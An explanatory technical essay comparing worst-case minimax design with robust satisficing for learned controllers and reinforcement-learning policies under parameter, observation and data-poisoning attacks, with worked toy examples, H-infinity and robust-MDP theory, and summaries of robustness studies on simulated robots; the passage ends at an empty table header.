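# Worst-case and satisficing robust optimisation for learned controllers and policies under parameter attacks

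## Learned controllers, what an attacker can change, and two ways to prepare

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on that system. Thermostats, autopilots and walking robots all use one. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, calls a controller a policy. Engineers used to derive controllers by hand from the physics, but now they often fit them to data. The result is a list of numbers, a handful for a simple controller and millions for a neural network. Anyone who can change those numbers, or the machine they were fitted for, can make a good controller dangerous.

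Designers have two main ways to prepare for parameter attacks. Worst-case optimisation, also called robust optimisation or minimax, assumes a limit on the attack and picks the design that performs best under the most damaging attack within that limit. Robust satisficing starts from a target, a level of cost or performance that the designer would accept, and picks the design that best protects that target against attacks of unknown size. The two methods can recommend different controllers for the same machine, and people disagree about which to trust when the disturbance comes from an attacker rather than from natural causes such as weather.

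### The loop and its numbers

A controller works in a feedback loop: it measures, acts, and then measures again after its own action has changed the system. The simplest version is linear. Write x(t) for the state of the system at step t (the angle and speed of a pendulum, say) and u(t) for the action. Then

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with u(t) = K x(t).

The matrix A describes how the state moves without any action, B how strongly each action pushes it, and K, the gain, how strongly the controller reacts. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the loop x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t). The loop is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, exactly when every eigenvalue of A + BK is smaller than 1 in absolute value. One way to choose among the stable gains is the linear quadratic regulator, which uses the K that minimises a weighted sum of the squared deviations of the state and the squared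 actions. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) uses it as a test case because it is about the simplest problem in optimal control and among the best understood.

Reinforcement learning uses a more general model, the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state, and a reward r(s, a) at each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later ones. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes π, and its weights, the numbers that multiply signals passing between layers, play the same role as K in the linear loop.

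Control theorists minimise costs and reinforcement learners maximise returns, but the two objectives differ only in sign. For example, *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) treats a linear system with a quadratic loss as a Markov decision process whose reward is minus that loss. Here, J is the designer's cost, R is the designer's return, and R = −J where both apply. The controller's own parameters are θ, whether these are the entries of K or the weights of a network.

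### Where an attacker can reach in

| Attack point | What the attacker does to the linear loop |
|---|---|
| The controller's own parameters | Rewrites K, so that the controller computes u = (K + δ)x |
| Parameters of the controlled system | Changes A or B, for instance by disabling part of an actuator |
| Observations | Feeds the controller a false x while the true state carries on |
| Actions | Alters u on its way to the actuator |
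| Training data | Falsifies the records from which the designer estimates A and B or fits K |

Strictly speaking, only the first two are parameter attacks. The distinction matters because a design can tolerate large changes in the machine but only very small ones in its own coefficients.

Attacks on training data differ in that they happen before a controller exists. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, study a designer who does not know A or B and works only from recorded runs. They prove that an attacker can falsify the recorded states so that every gain that looks stabilising on the records destabilises the real machine. The attacker needs neither a model of the machine nor any knowledge of the design method. The attacker does not alter K or the machine directly, but the result is the same kind of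 mismatch between gain and machine that a direct parameter attack produces.

Surveys of attacks on learned policies deal mostly with false observations, and their findings may not carry over to altered weights. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, list the environment, sensors, reward signal, stored experience and actuators as places to attack a learning agent, but their table of published attacks has columns only for observations, states and rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include a category for attacks that alter a model's structure, parameters or weights, and they note that such attacks are hard to notice because the policy misbehaves on ordinary inputs. But the studies they describe in that category copy policies by watching or querying them, rather than altering them. Most work on altered weights comes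 from people who study bit flips in computer memory.

### Small changes, many steps

A controller's error carries over to later steps, because each action sets the state from which it must choose the next one. An image classifier's error produces one wrong label and doesn't affect how it handles the next picture.

A made-up system with a single number for its state, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), shows the effect. Without control, any deviation grows by a fifth per step. Setting u(t) = K x(t) with gain K = −0.8 brings the growth factor down to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which shrinks a disturbance to about a ten-thousandth of its size in ten steps. If an attacker changes the stored gain to −0.1, the factor becomes 1.1, and the disturbance grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten steps and 117 times after fifty. An attack on the machine that cuts the actuator to an eighth of its strength has the same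 effect, because even with the original gain the factor is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

Feedback also keeps the damage mild over a fairly wide range of attacks. If the attacker had managed only −0.3, the factor would be 0.9, and the loop would be sluggish but every disturbance would still fade. Near the edge of stability, however, damage grows rapidly, so a small error in the assumed attack size can lead to a large error in the predicted damage.

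Learned policies show the same build-up in a messier form. Wu and colleagues observe that an attack on a policy may take several steps to have a visible effect, and that in robot manipulation and navigation, small deviations in the actions can accumulate until the system fails. In the threat model of *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker adds a small false signal to what the policy observes, while the physical state still follows the true dynamics. Each misjudged action therefore leaves the robot in a slightly wrong state, and the next decision starts from there. This attacker has to keep interfering, whereas one who alters a stored weight only has to act once, because the change affects the policy at every step.

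*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a policy learned in an ideal environment may fail catastrophically after small changes in the task, whether or not those changes are adversarial.

### How much the attacker may change

A designer has to assume some limit on the attacker. As Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025) explain in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, an opponent who can make any change at all can push every choice to the worst possible outcome, so all choices are equally bad and no design is better than another. This limit is the attack budget, ε, and its unit depends on what the attacker changes. For a gain, the natural measure is a distance, such as the length of the vector of changes or the largest change in any one entry. For digital memory, it may be the number of altered bits. Behzadan and Munir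 give the example of an attacker on a camera who can alter only a limited number of pixels per step, and only one in every N frames.

The choice of unit is easy to overlook and hard to get right. The observation attacks on robots just described limit the change to each sensor reading in its raw units, so the same ε means different things in different environments. The problem is, if anything, worse with gains, because a change of 0.4 is trivial for a gain of 50 but two thirds of the way to instability in the small system above.

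Once there is a budget, the set of attacks it permits follows. Write δ for an attack and d(δ) for its size. The uncertainty set is

Δ(ε) = { δ : d(δ) ≤ ε },

a ball of radius ε around "no attack". In a Markov decision process the natural set is one of transition models. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, describes the classical approach: replace the single nominal model P with a set of models and look for a policy whose worst return over the set is high. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise defines a policy's robust return as the minimum over the set. Nothing in these definitions requires an enemy. The set may just as well describe honest ignorance about friction or wind.

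Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) explain in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* that the designer specifies the uncertainty set without using probabilities, and is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the true values lie inside it. The method gives no guarantee against an attack even slightly larger than ε.

### The two objectives

The baseline is the nominal design, which assumes the model is correct and minimises J(θ, 0), the cost with no attack. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, recall Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's old finding that the actual cost of such designs can far exceed the cost the designer expected, even when the parameters are only slightly off.

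Worst-case optimisation chooses the controller parameters θ that

minimise over θ: max { J(θ, δ) : δ ∈ Δ(ε) }.

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who chooses the attack within the budget ε that gives the highest cost. The outer minimum represents the designer, who has to choose first. With returns instead of costs, the signs flip and the designer maximises the minimum of R(θ, δ).

Robust satisficing fixes a target τ, the highest acceptable cost. In its simplest form it chooses the θ that

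maximise over θ: max { ε ≥ 0 : J(θ, δ) ≤ τ for every δ ∈ Δ(ε) }.

Satisficing design looks for the controller that still meets the target under the largest attacks. When performance is measured by return instead of cost, meeting the target means R(θ, δ) ≥ τ. A second form minimises fragility, κ, the rate at which results can fall short of the target per unit of attack. A worst-case designer chooses the attack budget and gets a guaranteed cost, while a satisficing designer chooses an acceptable cost and gets the attack budget the controller can withstand.

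The one-number system can be solved by hand. It starts at a deviation of 1, and J is the sum of x² + u² over all steps, including the start. If the gain in force is g = K + δ, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 + g, and J = (1 + g²) / (1 − (1.2 + g)²) as long as the loop is stable. The attacker can shift the stored gain once, by at most ε in either direction. Three designers choose as follows, the worst-case one with ε = 0.4 and the satisficing one with τ = 4.

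| Design | Gain K | Cost with no attack | Worst cost for attacks up to 0.4 | Largest attack that keeps cost at or below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −0.79 | 1.95 | 3.35 | 0.44 |
| Worst-case | −0.87 | 1.97 | 2.63 | 0.52 |
| Satisficing | −0.96 | 2.04 | 2.92 | 0.61 |

Each design performs best on the measure it optimises. The unattacked costs differ only slightly in this toy example, but that does not hold in general. The gap between −0.87 and −0.96 is not evidence that the methods disagree in principle, because the budget of 0.4 and the target of 4 were not chosen to correspond.

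Both ideas are older than learned controllers. The worst-case rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to Sniedovich (2011) in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, Wald adapted von Neumann's theory of games by making Nature the second player. The decision maker chooses, and Nature responds with the least favourable state. Herbert Simon coined the term "satisficing". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and sorts offers by whether they reach that price. He proposed looking for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

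### An opponent is not an error

An attacker may deliberately target a controller's weaknesses, whereas Wald's hostile Nature was a modelling device, since natural disturbances such as wind do not seek out weaknesses. This difference matters more as the number of parameters grows. For small parameter changes, the increase in J is roughly its slope in the direction of the change times the size of the change. An attacker who knows the slopes can put the whole change in the direction where J rises fastest. A random change of the same size typically has an effect smaller by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of parameters, which is a factor of about a thousand for a million weights. A policy can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

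Attackers also benefit from choosing when to attack. Behzadan and Munir report experiments on Atari games in which attackers falsified only a quarter of the observations, at the moments when the agent's best and worst actions differed most, and did as much damage as attackers who falsified all of them. These attacks targeted observations, but choice helps in other kinds of attack too. This is also why Behzadan and Munir distinguish security from safety. A driving policy proven to avoid collisions can still crash if somebody tampers with its sensors, because the proof doesn't account for tampering.

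The two schools draw different conclusions from this. A worst-case designer reasons that if the attacker will look for the most damaging attack, the design should plan for that attack rather than for average random errors. A satisficing designer agrees that the attacker chooses the direction, but adds that the attacker also chooses the size and does not announce it. On this view, ε is a guess about the attacker's resources. Saday and colleagues note that if ε is too large, the design sacrifices ordinary performance to guard against attacks that never come, and if it is too small, the design is overconfident. Real attackers complicate both positions, since many do not know the weights or the machine well enough to find the worst attack, even when they have the resources for it.

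## The case for preparing for the worst attack

The argument for worst-case design is that an attacker may know the controller well enough to search for its weaknesses. Anyone who buys a product containing a controller can try to read out the controller's gains or weights, or query it until they have a working copy. With a copy, they can simulate the loop, compare thousands of candidate attacks and use the most damaging one. The relevant measure against such an attacker is therefore the maximum of J(θ, δ) over the uncertainty set.

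A bound on the average cost does not protect against a deliberate attacker. Suppose a designer shows that the average cost over some distribution of attacks is at most 4. An attacker need not follow that distribution and can choose a single δ after reading θ, for which the cost may be higher. If instead J(θ, δ) ≤ 4 for every δ in Δ(ε), the bound holds whether δ comes from wear, a faulty memory chip or an opponent who has studied the design, as long as δ stays inside the set. The designer could publish θ without weakening this guarantee.

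Averages also mislead people who compare finished designs. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested five trained agents against 432 attackers, each a neural network trained to do as much harm as possible. The agent that ranked first by mean or median return failed catastrophically against some of the attackers, while a lower-ranked agent had no such failures. An opponent who could run the same comparison would use one of the attacks that worked.

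### Random tests and designed attacks

The advantage an attacker gains by choosing errors, rather than leaving them to chance, is clearest in a linear control loop. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) studied a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, using a linearised model of the cart. Their attacker could falsify the measured angle by up to 0.07 degrees at every step. In a million steps of random errors of that size, the pole never tilted more than about 0.07 degrees from upright. A designed sequence of 2,500 errors, none of them larger, tilted it by 0.44 degrees.

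Let h(k) be the tilt k steps after a single error of size 1. In a linear loop the effects add up, so the tilt at step T is the sum of h(T − t) w(t) over all earlier errors w(t). To design the worst sequence, the attacker gives each error the maximum size w_max and the same sign as h(T − t). Every term is then positive, and the total is w_max · Σ|h(k)|. Errors of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and their typical total is only about w_max · √(Σh(k)²). The gap is widest in a loop that keeps oscillating long after a disturbance, where the designed sequence pushes in time with the oscillation.

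Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, found the same thing in walking robots. They first tested a simple neural controller for a four-legged robot walking forward on flat simulated ground. Engineers usually test such controllers with pushes of random strength or direction, so the team ran four standard tests of this kind, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. None of the tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. A neural network trained to aim and time the pushes, under the same force limit, made the robot fall every time. By the usual statistical rule, no falls in 1,000 independent trials means that fewer than about 0.3% of random pushes would cause one. That estimate may well be right, but it doesn't measure the risk from pushes that an attacker aims.

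People are not much better than random tests at finding these weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to push the simulated robot and interfere with its steering commands using a joystick. Three of them made it fall, after 4 to 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker, given a similar view of the robot and limited to five changes of force per second, needed 1.4 seconds.

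The team then attacked a much stronger controller, used by the robots that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American underground navigation contest. The attacker could falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and alter the speed commands it received. These attacks destabilised the robot both in simulation and on the real machine. When the orientation limit was 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both. The robot's estimator errs by almost 3 degrees on an ordinary indoor floor, so the falsified estimates were about as inaccurate as those the controller normally handles. In simulation, attacks through any two of three channels (false orientation, false commands and pushes on the feet) destabilised the robot within the limits the team had set, but attacks through only one did not.

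These attackers pushed the body or falsified inputs but did not change the stored parameters, so the studies are indirect evidence about parameter attacks. With parameter attacks too, a search finds failures that sampling misses, and it needs only a simulator and some computing time.

### H-infinity control as a game

Control theorists had a method for designing against the worst disturbance well before anyone trained a policy by reinforcement learning on a robot. Scherer, in *Theory of Robust Control*, presents it as a game between two players. In continuous time, the system is

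dx/dt = A x + B₁w + B₂u, z = C₁x + D₁₂u,

where u is the controller's action, w is a disturbance and z collects whatever the designer wants to keep small, usually the deviations of the state and the control effort. The energy of a signal is the integral of its squared size over time, and ‖w‖ is the square root of that energy. The H-infinity norm of the closed loop is the largest value that ‖z‖/‖w‖ can take over all disturbances of finite energy. It also equals the loop's highest amplification at any frequency, so a loop with a sharp resonance has a large norm.

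To keep this ratio below some level γ, let one player choose u and the other choose w, with the payoff

∫ ( |z|² − γ²|w|² ) dt.

The controller minimises the payoff and the disturbance maximises it. The second term penalises the disturbance's energy, so the game needs no fixed attack budget. If the controller can keep the payoff at or below zero for every disturbance w when the system starts at rest, then ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ for every w.

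The solution rests on a single matrix Y, which solves the Riccati equation

AᵀY + YA + Y(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)Y + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0.

Scherer assumes that z contains no cross terms between state and action, and that Y satisfies a stability condition. Completing the square then shows that, for a system that starts at ξ and settles back to zero, the payoff equals

ξᵀYξ + ∫ |u + B₂ᵀYx|² dt − γ² ∫ |w − γ⁻²B₁ᵀYx|² dt.

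The controller can make the first integral zero by playing u = −B₂ᵀYx. The remaining integral can only lower the payoff, so the payoff never exceeds ξᵀYξ for any disturbance. The worst disturbance, w = γ⁻²B₁ᵀYx, reaches that value.

Scherer also proves that the value of the game stays the same if the order of play is reversed. This strongly supports the worst-case approach, because it means that in this game a designer who commits to the feedback gains first, in full view of the opponent, does as well against the worst disturbance as one who chooses them after learning the disturbance.

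A smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee, but no controller can achieve a γ below some threshold. Engineers find the threshold by testing values of γ and halving the search interval each time. As γ goes to infinity, the disturbance term vanishes from the equation and the method returns the ordinary quadratic controller.

The one-number system from the previous section shows the effect. With a disturbance w added, the system becomes x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t). Let z consist of x and u. For a stabilising gain K, the largest amplification from w to z is √(1 + K²) / (1 − |1.2 + K|). The nominal gain of −0.79 gives 2.16. The lowest value is 1.56, at K = −1.2. This gain cancels the whole deviation in a single step but raises the unattacked cost from 1.95 to 2.44.

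Parameter attacks fit the same scheme, because an attacker who shifts the stored gain by δ adds a disturbance w = δx to the next state. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability as long as the size of δ times the amplification from w to x is below 1. With K = −0.8 that amplification is 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the loop stays stable under every attack smaller than 0.6, even if the attacker changes δ at every step. The limit is exact here, because a shift of +0.6 brings the growth factor to 1. With many parameters the theorem tends to be too pessimistic, because it allows w to be any signal and doesn't account for which parameters the attacker can change. Scherer describes a finer test, the structured singular value, which does account for this.

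All of this assumes that the linear model is right. In the model, the gain bound holds for disturbances of any size, but a real motor has a maximum torque, which a large enough disturbance will exceed.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the game, called a robust Markov decision process, for systems that move between states at random. Each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state. As Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with the most harmful distribution in P(s, a). They trace the model to work by Nilim and El Ghaoui and by Iyengar in the early 2000s.

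The best return that the agent can guarantee from state s, written V(s), satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a: { r(s, a) + β · min over p in P(s, a): Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

Here β is the discount factor, a number below 1. The equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the inner minimum, where the attacker picks p. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for V converges to the solution, because each pass multiplies the error by at most β. The inner minimum is easy to compute for common sets of allowed p. For instance, if the attacker may move a tenth of the probability, they take it from the best next states and give it to the worst one.

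Small attacks at each step add up. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, an agent has to get through three steps, each with a nominal success probability of 0.5. At each step, the environment can shift the probabilities of success and failure by a Euclidean distance of 0.2. This lowers the chance of success at each step to 0.36, and the chance of getting through all three from 12.5% to 4.6%.

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, which is correct only if the attacker's choice for one state-action pair does not restrict their choices for the others. This assumption is called rectangularity because the set of all possible models is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

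Parameter attacks usually violate the rectangularity assumption. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then drag a crate, and an attacker sets the friction of the floor once. On the slipperiest floor, the robot climbs successfully with probability 0.5 and drags successfully with probability 0.9. On the stickiest floor, these probabilities are swapped, and between the two extremes both change linearly with friction. The attacker can therefore reduce the probability of completing both tasks to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, but no lower. A rectangular model lets the attacker choose a slippery ramp and a sticky floor for the crate, which gives a worst case of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is still a valid lower bound, but it assumes an attack that cannot happen, so a designer who relies on it may reject a good policy.

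Dropping the assumption makes the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", and builds a process that jumps to a random clause and checks its three terms in turn. For each variable, the attacker sets one number between 0 and 1 that applies to every check of that variable. A check of x₁ succeeds with probability ξ₁, and a check of "not x₁" with probability 1 − ξ₁. The process gives a reward of 1 only if all three checks fail. The attacker can therefore force the expected return to zero exactly when some true/false assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem. The agent in this process has no choices to make, so even computing the worst case of one fixed policy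 is NP-hard.

For some purposes, return is the wrong thing to guarantee. Asadi and colleagues point out that a car should put avoiding collisions before saving energy, but a sum of rewards can let energy savings offset collisions. Their algorithms check whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1 against every choice in a rectangular set. For this objective, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, and they ran the method on examples with thousands of states.

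Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, object that fixed uncertainty sets cannot capture an opponent who reacts to the policy, such as a driver who blocks an aggressive merge. This seems too strong mathematically, because a robust Markov decision process already takes the minimum after the policy is fixed. In practice, though, a designer who draws a set around a nominal model of traffic has little reason to think that it contains the ways other drivers might respond. Ganguly and colleagues therefore give the opponent its own policy and maximise the worst-case return subject to a minimum level of safety.

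They also notice that the attacker who most reduces the return may not be the one who most reduces safety. The quadruped experiments support this. When Shi and colleagues trained an attacker only to minimise the robot's walking reward, it degraded the walking but never made the robot fall. To produce falls, they had to reward the attacker for them directly. A minimax design protects against an attacker with the objective in its formula, but a real attacker may have a different objective.

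### Training against an adversary

A walking robot has far too many states for the robust Bellman equation, and all those states share the same uncertain parameters, such as mass and friction. Deep reinforcement learning therefore approximates the minimax. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) does this with M2TD3, an algorithm for attacks on, or errors in, the controlled system's physical parameters. M2TD3 searches for the policy θ with the highest worst-case return over an assumed range of parameter values ω, which stay fixed during each run. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from a state, an action and a value of ω. Each update moves θ a small step to raise the predicted return and ω a small step to lower it.

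The obvious alternative is to train the policy fully against the current adversary, then the adversary fully against the current policy, and repeat. Tanabe and colleagues show that this can diverge, using the function y² − x² + αxy, which one player maximises through x and the other minimises through y. The best replies are x = αy/2 and y = −αx/2, so each full round multiplies the position by −α²/4. When α is above 2, the players move further from the solution at zero each round.

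Small simultaneous steps can also fail, because the worst ω may jump from one end of the range to the other as the policy improves, leaving a single candidate ω stuck. M2TD3 keeps five candidates, updates whichever is currently worst, and replaces those that are rarely the worst or are too close to another. In a pendulum task with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate and 822 with five.

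The team compared the methods on 19 simulated tasks. Domain randomisation, the usual alternative, draws ω at random for each training run and so optimises the average return. RARL, an earlier method, alternates between training the policy and training an adversary. The table gives the worst-case return on five of the tasks, with the number of uncertain parameters after each task's name.

| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL |
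|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | −1,770 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 153 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 2,190 | 90 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 93,300 | 96,800 | 52,900 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | −520 |

M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, and usually a lower average. On the other six, domain randomisation had the better worst case, even though it does not optimise for it. Two of these six tasks had a deliberately narrow range of parameters. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns barely vary over the range, a good average already means a good worst case, while max-min training is less stable and can settle on a mediocre policy. The theoretical advantage of optimising for the worst case therefore depends on solving the max-min problem well, which current methods do only some of the time.

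Another baseline, M3DDPG, assumes that the adversary can choose a new ω at every step. It reached only 890 on Walker 1. As with the ramp and the crate, the policy is trained against a stronger attacker than the task contains and becomes too cautious.

The worst case in these results is an estimate. The team tested ten values of each parameter and took the lowest return on the resulting grid of 10, 100 or 1,000 points, so a policy could still fail at values between those points.

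Training an adversary also takes time, and Andam and colleagues avoid it by reusing ordinary training runs. Their method, Advis, defends against false observations. It first computes how far a false observation within the budget could shift the policy's output. From this it constructs an approximate worst-case policy π_wc, which gives good actions the lowest probability the attacker could force and bad actions the highest. It then estimates the return of π_wc by importance sampling, reweighting runs in which no attack took place:

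estimated return under attack = average over runs of R × Π [ π_wc(a | s) / π(a | s) ].

If the ordinary policy takes an action with probability 0.5 and the attacked policy with 0.4, that step multiplies the run's weight by 0.8. A run full of actions that an attack would make unlikely therefore gets little weight. Multiplying the factors along the run lets the estimate reflect attacks that build up over many steps, but it also makes the estimate unstable. Fifty factors of 0.8 shrink a weight to about a hundred-thousandth, and a few runs then dominate the average. Advis limits this problem by using short stretches of each run and raising the attack budget gradually during training.

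Andam and colleagues tested Advis and five other defences on three simulated walking or running robots. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent and reported the agent's return under the strongest attacker. One of the other defences, WocaR-RL, trains an extra network to estimate the worst case.

| Environment | Advis: no attack / strongest attack | WocaR-RL: no attack / strongest attack | Best of the other five under strongest attack |
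|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 / 4,111 | 5,666 / −89 | 4,028 |
| Hopper | 2,600 / 1,569 | 3,317 / 596 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 / 2,155 | 6,403 / 185 | 1,624 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the defence with the highest return without an attack had the lowest return under attack. Advis had the highest return under attack in all three environments, but its lead on HalfCheetah was much smaller than the spread between training runs, and its results on Walker2d varied widely.

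The more important finding may be that the attacker settings that did most damage to one defence overlapped little with those that did most damage to another, so testing with a fixed set of attackers will miss the weak points of some defences. Earlier studies used between 30 and about 200 attackers, so some of their agents probably looked more robust than they were. Even testing with 2,328 attackers gives only an upper limit on the true worst-case return, because a stronger attacker could push the measured return lower.

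A mathematical bound would settle the matter, and one exists. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that false observations cannot lower the return by more than

2 r_max / (1 − β)² × D,

where r_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value and D is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. The bound explains why penalising D during training helps. As a guarantee it is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 the constant is 20,000 r_max, while the return always lies between −100 r_max and 100 r_max. The bound therefore rules something out only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

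### Proofs for trained controllers

A policy trained against an adversary may be safe only from attacks like those used in training. Shi and colleagues showed this by deliberately limiting an attacker to pushing a robot sideways in one direction. They retrained the walking controller against it, then let a new attacker push in both directions. The new attacker made the robot fall, mostly by pushing from the side the first could not use. Retraining the stronger controller against a wider range of attacks worked better. Fresh attackers failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, though a successful attack that they did not find may still exist.

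Certification replaces the search for the worst attack with a proof. Wang and colleagues look for self-sustaining limits on the measurements. If the measurements stay within these limits, the network's output stays within a known range, and the loop's response to that range keeps the measurements within the limits. On the cart and pole, this method certified the controller against attacks 5.3 times as large as an older method could, which used only a bound on the network's steepness. For small attacks, the certified limit matched what their designed attack could achieve, so the certificate was tight. For larger attacks, there was a gap between the two, and nobody knows whether the controller is safe within it.

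Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train the controller together with a region of states and a storage function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the upright position. A proof that the controller is robust must show that a system starting in the region never leaves it, and that V rises by no more than the disturbance can account for. Training searches for points that violate either condition and adjusts the controller and V to fix them. This search doesn't prove that the conditions hold, so afterwards a verification program, α,β-CROWN, divides the region into small boxes and computes a guaranteed bound on each.

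They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, half a metre long, that a motor must hold upright. In the first experiment, an unknown torque of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum disturbs the pendulum, and the certificate bounds the gain from this torque to the state, as in H-infinity control. The certified region has an area of 12.5 in units of angle times angular speed. This is about 78 times the 0.16 certified by an older method, which replaces each nonlinear part of the system with a simple quadratic bound. Most of the improvement came from better verification, which certified an area of 8.2 for the original controller before any training. The gain bound of 100 is loose, and the proof that the pendulum stays in the region is probably the more useful result.

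The second experiment is closer to a parameter attack. The motor's torque can differ from the command by up to 25% in either direction, and the difference can change at every moment. This covers an attacker who weakens the motor to 75% of its strength or strengthens it to 125%. The method certified stability over an area of 8.1, compared with 0.80 for the older method, and training and verification took just under two hours in total.

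Within those limits, the guarantee is much stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, but the limits are narrow. The proof applies to a mathematical model that advances in steps of a hundredth of a second, and to a controller with eight artificial neurons. It takes the controller's own weights as given, so it offers no general protection if an attacker rewrites them. The designer also has to choose the 25% without guidance from the theory. The certificate would not cover the attack in the previous section that cut an actuator to an eighth of its strength, because that attack falls far outside this set.

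## The case for fixing a satisfactory target

A designer who has to guess the size of an attack often knows quite well what the controller has to achieve. A delivery drone must stay inside its corridor, and an insulin pump must keep blood sugar within a range that doctors consider safe. Supporters of robust satisficing think a design method should start from these known requirements.

Proponents of a fixed target also object that a worst-case design ignores attacks outside its uncertainty set. Two controllers with the same worst-case cost for attacks up to size ε count as equally good, even if a slightly larger attack would make one sluggish and crash the other. Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Satisficing MDPs* that such a design may break its constraints by any amount outside the set. A guarantee that weakens as attacks grow, but still holds for attacks of any size,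 would help a designer who has set ε too low.

The argument is weaker where the task doesn't supply a target. Returns in reinforcement learning are often sums of arbitrary reward points, and nobody can say whether a walking robot needs 3,000 or 4,000. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) compares the two methods for a seller who doesn't know what buyers will pay. It recommends worst-case design to people who want as much revenue as possible and satisficing to people with a target to hit. A controller's safety limit is a target of this kind.

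### Two ways to protect a target

For a controller with parameters θ, let W(θ, ε) be the highest cost that any attack of size ε or less can cause. W never falls as ε grows. The maximum-radius form, which is the satisficing rule from the first section, picks the θ with the largest ε*(θ), the attack size up to which W(θ, ε) ≤ τ. Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026) apply a closely related idea to product design in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*. Several versions of a material may be durable enough, and the researchers choose among them by how well each tolerates disturbances to its inputs.

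The minimum-fragility form rates a controller by

κ*(θ) = min { κ ≥ 0 : J(θ, δ) ≤ τ + κ · d(δ) for every δ },

and picks the θ with the smallest κ*. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, describe this number as the worst violation of the target per unit of deviation. The condition amounts to requiring W(θ, ε) ≤ τ + κε at every attack size, as Kurtz and van Parys point out. On a graph of W against ε, the maximum radius is where the curve crosses the horizontal line at height τ. The fragility is the slope of the flattest straight line that starts at height τ, where ε is zero, and never dips below the curve.

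A maximum radius of 0.6 gives no information about an attack of size 0.61. A fragility of 2 means that an attack of any size can push the cost above the target by at most twice that size, so by at most 6 for an attack of size 3. But it doesn't guarantee that the target holds under even the smallest attack.

The minimum-fragility form can fail on control loops. In the one-number system from the first section, a large enough shift in the stored gain makes the loop unstable and the cost infinite. No finite κ then satisfies the inequality, so the method can't be used to separate good gains from bad ones. The designer has to limit either the possible attacks or the possible damage. Suppose a safety stop caps the cost at 20 under any attack. With the target still at 4, the two forms give the following results.

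| Form | Gain K | Cost with no attack | Maximum radius ε* | Fragility κ* | Worst cost, attacks up to 0.5 | Worst cost, attacks up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
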